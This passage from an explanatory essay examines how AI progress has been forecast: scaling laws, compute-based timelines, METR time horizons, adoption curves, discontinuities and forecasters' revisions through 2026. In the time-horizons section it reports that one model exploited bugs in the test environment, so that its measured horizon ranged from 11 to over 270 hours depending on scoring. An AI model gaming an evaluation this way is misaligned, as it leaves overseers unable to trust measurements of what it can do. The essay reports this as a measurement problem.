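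One mechanical precaution against this is to cap forecasts at a minimum and maximum. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that, among winning bots in an autumn 2025 survey, this practice had the strongest correlation with better results (0.48). A cap prevents the "literally no chance" error, but it doesn't help a forecaster decide when to abandon a theory.

Another precaution is to have the model forecast as someone with different experience. Stevanović asked Claude and ChatGPT to forecast 2021 inflation, both as an economist who had worked through the 1970s and as one whose career began in the mid-2000s. Both personas received the same data and instructions. The older one gave higher forecasts early in the year, and the gap narrowed as the figures came in. The models' training data already covered what happened in 2021, so the comparison assumes that this knowledge raised both personas'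 forecasts equally. Because the experiment used only data from 2021, it also can't show how much accuracy the older persona would lose in a year when inflation stayed low.

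## Which theories do AI forecasts rest on, and where have they broken?

The formulas that came closest to predicting 2021's inflation used data from the 1970s, but AI forecasters have no comparable episode to draw on because the trends they rely on are only a few years old. Most of their forecasts extend one of four trends: the fall in models' error as developers train them at larger scale, the growth in computing power used to train them, the length of the tasks AI systems can finish, and the number of people who use them.

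### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted curve linking an AI model's error to the compute, data and parameters that went into training it. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations, and parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. A language model's error, called its loss, measures how badly it predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted the curve

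loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 is the error that no amount of training removes, because text is partly unpredictable.

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives a predicted loss of 1.94. Increasing both tenfold takes about a hundred times the compute and lowers the predicted loss only to 1.81.

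A forecaster can go wrong even if the curve stays correct. Developers may run short of good text, so that D stops growing. They may also improve a model in ways the formula leaves out, such as further training after it has finished learning from text. And forecasters can't tell from a loss of 1.81 what the model will be able to do.

That last gap matters most, because some abilities seem to arrive suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models did no better than guessing and large ones did much better. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, the model gets each step right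 independently with the same probability, and the answer counts only if all ten are right. The chance of a correct answer is then that probability raised to the tenth power, so steady improvement on each step can look like a sudden jump in the score.

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
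| 99% | 90% |

The left column can rise steadily for years while the right column stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic, scores rose smoothly instead of jumping.

A sudden rise in a score need not mean a sudden change in the model, and a forecaster who tracks partial credit may get some warning of the jump. But people often care most about the all-or-nothing score, since a proof with one wrong step is invalid. For a mathematician the jump is real, even if the model's accuracy per step rose gradually. Predicting when it will happen also requires knowing how many steps the problem has and how accuracy will grow, and forecasters seldom know either in advance.

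### Forecasts from compute

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra tried to date the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Her report, usually called Bio Anchors, used a simple formula:

years to wait = log(compute needed / compute available now) / log(yearly growth factor).

Compute here means effective compute, the amount of computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. To guess how much transformative AI would need, Cotra averaged several biological comparisons, such as the computation a human brain performs. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the required increase at about twelve orders of magnitude.

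Cotra, and Tom Davidson in his 2023 update of the model, expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that it grew 10.7-fold. Growth by twelve factors of ten takes 21.6 years at the slower rate and 11.7 at the faster one, so starting from 2020 it would be complete in about 2042 or about 2032. Using the full, more complicated models, Cotra got a median of 2053, and Davidson, who allowed for AI speeding up its own development, got 2043. When the analyst John Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, he got 2030.

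Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and chip prices, but they expected algorithms to become 30 percent more efficient each year, and the actual gain was about 200 percent. That difference accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7 on a log scale. Correcting it alone shortens the wait in the simple formula from 21.6 years to about 13.

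Cotra had taken the figure mainly from a study with six data points, which tracked how much compute was needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program. That amount halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68 percent a year. She then assumed slower progress on transformative AI, because nobody could practice on that goal directly. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that the measured speed varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and matching an old program was an easy task. Cotra wrote at the time that she had spent the least effort on this input.

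The theory that compute drives progress did well, but one badly measured number spoiled the forecast without any structural break. Its apparent precision made the error worse, because Cotra's model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, had objected that the model should have given each of its central inputs a range instead of a fixed value.

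### Time horizons

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes half the time. The nonprofit evaluator METR introduced the measure, and Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes. The method has two steps. METR gives each model about 230 tasks, mostly in software, fits a curve relating its success rate to the time people need, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. Then it fits an exponential to the results for successive models:

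horizon after t days = horizon now × 2^(t/d),

where d is the doubling time. In January 2026 METR (2026) estimated d at 196 days over the whole record and 131 days since 2023. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the series in November with harder tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. These doubling times imply growth of about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 10-fold a year.

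The exponential is a curve fitted to data, and no theory implies that it must continue. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a straight line and a hyperbola fitted the early data worse. It adds that an S-curve is a poor choice while growth shows no sign of slowing, because small differences in early data imply very different ceilings.

The measurements have also become much less certain as models have improved. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, tested in spring 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. METR has no measured human times for many of the long tasks, so it relies on estimates.

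Cheating caused a bigger problem in June, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR (2026) estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It considered none of the three a robust measurement.

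Equal multiples on this scale also need not mean equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) estimated from data how a task's difficulty for an AI rises with the time it takes humans, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model's time horizon can therefore grow from 3 to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

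AI forecasts are weakest where they infer performance on ordinary work from performance on test tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data that OpenAI and Google published on the work their own staff give to models. Faisal puts the resulting horizons at 80 percent reliability at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data for comparable models were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

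Employees may give models unusually hard or even impossible tasks, which would lower the internal figures. A forecaster could correct for a constant gap by dividing by 33, but Naam estimates that the gap has roughly tripled since June, which suggests that the two trends are growing at different rates. Anyone who forecasts the automation of real jobs from the test trend is also assuming that the gap will stay constant, which looks doubtful.

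Another difficulty is that nobody knows what horizon would let AI replace human programmers, as the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, noted in a 2026 update. The project now gives more weight to uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the update, put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the level needed at 20. Uplift minus 1 must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The starting value is uncertain, though. If uplift is only 1.2, near the top of what one METR study measured, the wait is 33 months, and if it is 4, as Anthropic's employees reported in a survey, the wait is 13 months.

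### Adoption curves

A diffusion model, in this sense, describes how a technology spreads through a population. The simplest version is the logistic S-curve,

users at time t = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))),

where K is the ceiling, r the speed of growth and m the moment when half of the eventual users have joined. Growth looks exponential at first, because each user brings in others, and slows as fewer people remain to join.

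ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and over 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's report on the later figure. The table shows the forecasts for late September 2026 that result from fitting a curve exactly through those two points, under different assumed ceilings.

| Assumed ceiling | Forecast for September 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 1.2 billion |
| 3 billion | 1.6 billion |
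| 6 billion | 1.9 billion |
| None (exponential) | 2.3 billion |

OpenAI announced 1.2 billion that month in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). The forecast with the lowest ceiling did best, but that ceiling may limit one product and not the technology. PPC Land reported in October 2026 that Google's Gemini app went from 650 million monthly users to over a billion in about the same year, so some of the growth may have gone to other products. The ceiling can also move when the product changes.

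User counts are a poor measure of AI's economic effects because they treat someone who asks one question a week the same as someone who has rebuilt a business around AI. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher than a year before, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large." The expectation that productivity would jump along with the number of users has been wrong so far, though slow diffusion of AI inside firms would produce the same numbers.

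### Measuring a jump in years

To judge whether any of these trends has broken, a forecaster needs a definition of a break that does not depend on how surprised people were. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would predict, and measures its size by how many years early the progress came. In its example, a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 units a year, and five years later a new invention takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls discontinuities of 10 to 100 years moderate and those over 100 years large.

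Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, is a good test case. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its time horizon as about 12 hours, against about 5 for Opus 4.5, released about 76 days earlier. At a doubling time of 131 days, that increase of 1.26 doublings would take 165 days, so the model came roughly three months early. But the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which puts the model anywhere from two months behind the trend to more than a year ahead of it.

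Three months of progress is tiny on the AI Impacts scale, which suits slower technologies. Ten years of progress at this pace would be 28 doublings, a factor of more than 200 million. Counting months is more useful for AI, as is asking whether a jump shifted the level of the trend or changed its slope. A shift in level makes later forecasts wrong by a constant amount of time, whereas a change in slope makes the error grow. A jump can do both, as in 1987, when a new material raised the record temperature for superconductors by 140 years' worth of progress, and the record then climbed at 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41.

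The group looked for discontinuities in 38 trends that it had chosen because they seemed likely to contain some. Twelve trends had at least one large, clear discontinuity, and about 1.4 percent of new data points produced one. The rate for ordinary trends is presumably lower. Chess programs' ratings showed no jump equal to even ten years of progress between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that helped start the deep-learning boom, did not produce such a jump either, although there were only two earlier years of competition results to compare it with.

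### The scaling wall of 2024

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from text, had leveled off. Many commentators concluded that AI progress had stalled.

Developers were already adding another input, the compute a model uses while answering. OpenAI had previewed o1, its first reasoning model, that September. Reasoning models learn by trial and error to work through a problem in writing before they answer, which takes far more compute. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time of METR's horizon had been about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

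Growth seems to have sped up without a jump. Greenblatt had thought horizons might reach 8 hours by then, but GPT-5 reached only about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Fithian's nearly flat stretch cannot explain the faster growth, because the leading models had passed 30 minutes by the end of 2024. If anything, that stretch made growth in the earlier years look faster.

The pretraining slowdown also seems to have been temporary. A METR report of November 24, 2026 showed a sudden improvement in OpenAI's pretraining loss, starting around March. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem, so the gains from two years of research arrived at once. This is one commenter's reading of public remarks, though he presents it as the default explanation. If he is right, the wall was an engineering failure at one company, and the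 loss curve held throughout. Sutskever's remark fairly described 2024, but the wall was a false alarm for anyone forecasting AI capabilities.

### ARC-AGI-3

When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, in March 2026, people could solve all of them and the leading models scored under 1 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent at its launch in September, according to Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). But scores can depend heavily on the test setup. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100 percent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent on the standard one, according to ARC Prize's November results, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

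The benchmark was eight months old and had no trend to break. Its designers chose puzzles that current models failed, so scores had to start near zero, and they cannot exceed 100 percent. The older ARC-AGI-2 followed a similar path, from 3 percent for o3 in May 2025 to 95.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. The measure is saturating. The 30-point gap between the two setups shows that the software around a model can matter as much as several months of progress.

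The gain in ability was still real, and part of it may come from a new input. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model without letting it write out any reasoning, and its time horizon on such tasks was probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same team had projected 30 minutes for the end of the decade, so the result arrived about three years early. Even 8 minutes, the bottom of the plausible range, exceeded the team's projection for 2028.

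The improvement was largest on puzzles, including the older ARC sets, and on other tasks that need many steps in sequence. Latent.Space calls the model "lightly looped," meaning it passes information through the same layers several times before answering. Looping would give the model more steps of hidden reasoning, which fits the results, though nobody has isolated the effect. The jump is plausible, but its size is uncertain because the test is close to saturation.

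### The proofs of autumn 2026

Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on October 6, 2026, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) adds that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, so it made progress on about 9 percent.

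According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the famous results in October included the Unique Games Conjecture, which limits how well fast algorithms can approximate many optimization problems, and a proof that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory. VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, followed in late November, along with solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization. The Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, was also resolved that month with the help of AI.

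The AI Impacts definition of a discontinuity can be applied to theoretical computer science and optimization by counting major problems solved. If researchers used to settle one such problem every five years (an invented rate), then settling five in seven weeks is 25 years of progress, a moderate discontinuity. If they used to settle one a year, it is about five years of progress, too small to count as a discontinuity. The size of the jump depends heavily on which problems count as major, but the process that produces proofs has changed, so this is very likely a structural break for anyone forecasting mathematics.

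It is much weaker evidence of a break in AI's own progress. An open problem is either solved or not, so the number solved can stay near zero while ability rises steadily, as in the ten-step example. Scores on Epoch AI's FrontierMath test had also been a warning. Leading models solved under 2 percent of the problems when the test was introduced in November 2024, but by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6 percent on the hardest ones, according to Latent.Space. The test had therefore become too easy to measure further gains a month before the proofs appeared, so forecasters couldn't use it to tell how much ability was still rising.

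### Has AI sped up its own development?

The most consequential possible break is in the rate of AI progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities at Anthropic, which makes Claude, had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. It measured them with an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the plausible range as about 1.3 to 3 times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), reports METR's guess that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up.

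Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what this would require. Training compute contributes to progress as well as better algorithms, so doubling the overall pace means improving algorithms perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Better algorithms in turn depend on both researchers' labor and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally,

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labor × experiment compute),

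and with the same experiment compute, labor must rise by the square of the speed-up, to between 4 and 9 times its old level. Cotra's estimate for today is about 10, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12. Employees may well overestimate how much AI helps them, and the equal weighting is an assumption.

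If this is right, AI labor is a new input that the original Bio Anchors calculation left out, and it can improve the AI that supplies it. Davidson's 2023 model allowed for that loop. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson considers the METR report strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, because a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow it. He adds that part of the recent gain came from research getting easier, as with the training methods behind reasoning models.

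Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The remaining public evidence is mainly the index scores, which can be interpreted another way. dprkay (2026) replotted them in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a one-time jump with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fits quite well.

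Both readings include a faster slope, so the trend has probably broken at Anthropic. METR's central estimate implies two years of progress at the old pace in each coming year, while the reading with a jump implies about 1.6. A few more model releases would help show which is right, provided the index doesn't saturate first.

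## How have forecasters revised their beliefs after AI surprises?

Several groups made numerical forecasts of AI progress before these surprises. Most underestimated it, but some missed by much more than others, and they reacted in different ways.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 172 questions about threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Thirty-eight had answers by 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the forecasts. The table shows the probability each group gave to four AI results that later occurred.

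| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.95 and the specialists' was 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible.

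On each of the four questions, the specialists assigned the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. These multiples are likelihood ratios in favor of the specialists' view of AI, and their product is about 65. That would be strong evidence if the questions were independent, but much the same progress in language models led to all four results. Treating them as one or two tests gives a ratio somewhere between 3 and 10.

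The superforecasters weren't pessimistic about all new technology. Their median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the specialists' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend or one that assumed no change, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen.

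The tournament also tested whether people with opposing views could persuade one another. The specialists were more worried about AI than the superforecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had changed the other's views much after four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments. The scored questions haven't settled the dispute either, because participants' accuracy on them had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk.

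### Forecasts about mathematics

AI researchers also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 of them answered a survey about when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carried a million-dollar reward. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, also one of the seven, followed in November with AI's help.

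In 2025 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked a similar question, and the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). If the chance is the same every year for 15 years, that works out to about 6 percent a year. So even this more optimistic forecast made a solution within the first year unlikely.

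Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the LEAP panel, gave a 7 percent chance of a solution by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, such as those in the FrontierMath test, and problems that need a new idea. He had also expected models to score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they scored 40 percent a year earlier.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a reasonable hedge, but it made the forecasts too low. He had also judged gains by percentage points. When scores grow exponentially, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20, so a low score can be much closer to a high one than it looks. Todd says he corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025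 and forecast better afterward.

By Todd's count, superforecasters and the general public underestimated recent progress most, AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He says that readers would have done well to assume that whatever those leaders expected within six months would take six to 18 months. That rule fits 18 months of unusually fast progress, and nobody has tested it on a slow period. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

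### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters did better over a single year. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked readers to predict how far AI would get by the end of 2025, and 421 people answered. Most were early in AI careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
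|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
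| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The Cybench forecast was 20 points too low. Of the few dozen respondents who explained their answers, some stressed how hard the test looked and did not extend its past trend. Many others thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores, since a model that is good at hacking invites scrutiny. Their forecasts depended on company behavior as well as model ability, and they overestimated how reluctant companies would be to report high scores.

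On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, respondents forecast higher scores than models achieved. They expected reasoning models to be well suited to the test and companies to train for it, and they thought scores would climb quickly once they reached the steep part of an S-curve. Epoch AI considers these arguments broadly right and thinks the error may have been due to chance.

Forecasters made their largest error on revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true figure at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, which from $6.4 billion gives at most $19.2 billion. A correct starting figure would therefore have closed less than a quarter of the gap between forecast and actual revenue. Most of the error came from underestimating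 growth, as revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8.

Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for the ability to act autonomously and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They doubted that models could give useful help to people without expert knowledge of such weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasts' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50 percent each time.

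Forecasts of benchmark results were more accurate than in 2022, partly because they covered a shorter period, one year, and because these respondents followed AI closely. Respondents who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

### The AI Futures Project changes direction twice

The AI Futures Project has published its revisions in more detail than any other group. Its best-known work is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and progress then speeds up enormously. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster can give 2027 a 20 percent chance, more than any other single year, and still think the event will probably come after 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo's own median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing,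 according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

The forecasts moved later during 2025. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an AI that could take over all of a leading company's programming was late 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was early 2032, according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026). Kokotajlo cited better models of the timeline and "slightly slower than expected progress in general." Greenblatt had reached a similar view in August 2025, after the large jumps he had thought possible that year did not happen.

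In April 2026 the forecasts moved back to earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's new median as the middle of 2028 and Lifland's as the middle of 2030. Both had concluded that METR's time horizon was doubling faster, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, while Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an AI would need from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

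A rough calculation shows how much each change mattered. The record that month was finishing 1.5-hour tasks 80 percent of the time. Counting three years of work as about 6,000 hours, getting there from 1.5 hours takes 12 doublings, or 66 months at the old rate. The faster doubling time reduces that to 48 months, and the lower requirement reduces it further to about 42. So about three quarters of the reduction came from a trend that METR measures, and the rest from Kokotajlo's judgment of how good one model seemed. The published change was smaller, about a year and a half, partly because the project's full model already allowed for progress to speed up.

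The November revision was the most sudden. In August, Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, had given a 50 percent chance that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029. The group defines this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. On November 10, Lifland and colleagues wrote that all of them now thought a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

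Their main reason was METR's report that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. They took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large in November. They kept the model but discarded every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimates, and the remaining ones gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. They also looked for mistakes in the model that could explain the low probability, but reached no firm conclusion.

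Discarding futures in this way treats METR's estimate as a fact. METR called its view of AI's share a guess, and it is safer to treat it as a noisy signal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that METR would report such a speed-up 80 percent of the time if it were real and 10 percent of the time if it were not. Someone who had given it a 4 percent chance should then believe it with probability

0.04 × 0.8 / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 0.25.

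Someone who started at 20 percent should reach 67 percent. So the group's conclusion is reasonable if its members suspected that their model's 4 percent was too low, but hasty if they trusted that figure.

They also checked the conclusion with simpler methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's ability to choose good experiments gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it had automated gave late 2027, and extending its staff's estimates of their own speed-up gave mid-2028. These methods agree fairly well, but they mostly rely on information from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent sources.

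### Scoring a scenario

The project also revised its forecasts by checking how closely events were following *AI 2027*. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable quantities were advancing at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which would put the scenario's period of runaway progress between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought 75 percent was closer. The figure depends on how the predictions are combined. In February, the mean of the individual predictions was 75 percent and the median was 84 percent, but grouping similar predictions first gave 58 to 66 percent.

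Todd notes that the scenario projected annualized revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose staff had helped estimate the scenario's dates, made a less formal check in April 2026 and pointed to several events that resembled the story. The Pentagon had signed a contract with Anthropic. A new Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had developed powerful hacking abilities as a by-product of learning to program, and Anthropic had limited its release to about 40 organizations.

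After listing these parallels, FutureSearch moved its forecast for superhuman programmers by only a year, from 2032 to 2031. It had expected a long wait because of research bottlenecks, companies' commercial distractions and government interference, and it still considered all three real. A small revision also made sense because the parallels were weak evidence. Anyone comparing a long story with a year of news will find some matches, and FutureSearch acknowledged that it could not measure how many of the details had come true.

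### The LEAP panel and other forecasters

The LEAP panel answered the same question twice, which shows how a broad group changed its mind. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, panelists estimated where AI would stand in 2040 on Nate Silver's scale, which rates technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8, agriculture is a 9 and the rise of humans is a 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average estimate rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters and from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public.

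Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74 percent changed their answer by at most one point, 15 percent raised it by more than a point and 11 percent lowered it by more than a point. AI had advanced quickly in between, so many of the decreases were probably noise from people answering a vague question slightly differently the second time. Some of the increases probably were too. The question was also about 2040, so a forecaster who already expected AI to matter as much as electricity by then had little reason to change their answer when progress came sooner than expected.

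The panel's forecast of METR's time horizon is easier to score. At the end of April, the longest tasks that models completed 80 percent of the time took people 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 3.1 hours.

The median expert's forecast of 3.4 hours by December implied a doubling time of about 216 days. METR had put the doubling time at 131 days since 2023 and 196 days over the whole record, so the median expert expected slower growth than either. At the 131-day pace, the forecast would have been nearly 6 hours, as Todd had predicted, and 8-hour tasks would follow in early 2027. The median expert expected 8-hour tasks in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2028. The superforecasters thus expected faster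 progress than the experts did, the reverse of 2022.

The panel's dates for artificial general intelligence remain far later than the AI Futures Project's. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most panelists would agree that AI could outperform skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. Asked when this would happen if it did, the median expert answered around 2050 and superforecasters answered 2047. Allowing for the 20 percent chance that it doesn't happen before 2100 moves the experts' even-odds date to between 2050 and 2065. The panel gave these answers about six months before METR's report, so they don't show how the panel reacted to it.

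Greenblatt revised his forecast by more than the panel did. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raised his estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to just under 30 percent. This multiplied the odds by about 2.4. He had seen models complete very large programming tasks when a computer could easily check the result. He also warned that his guesses were unstable.

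Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast about AI, changed direction as the AI Futures Project did. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls that opinion reversed as he was finishing a video explaining why experts' timelines had lengthened. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they needed another decade, but two months later he wrote that they were transforming his profession. Wiblin attributes the change mainly to Claude Opus 4.5, which many programmers found they could trust with whole projects.

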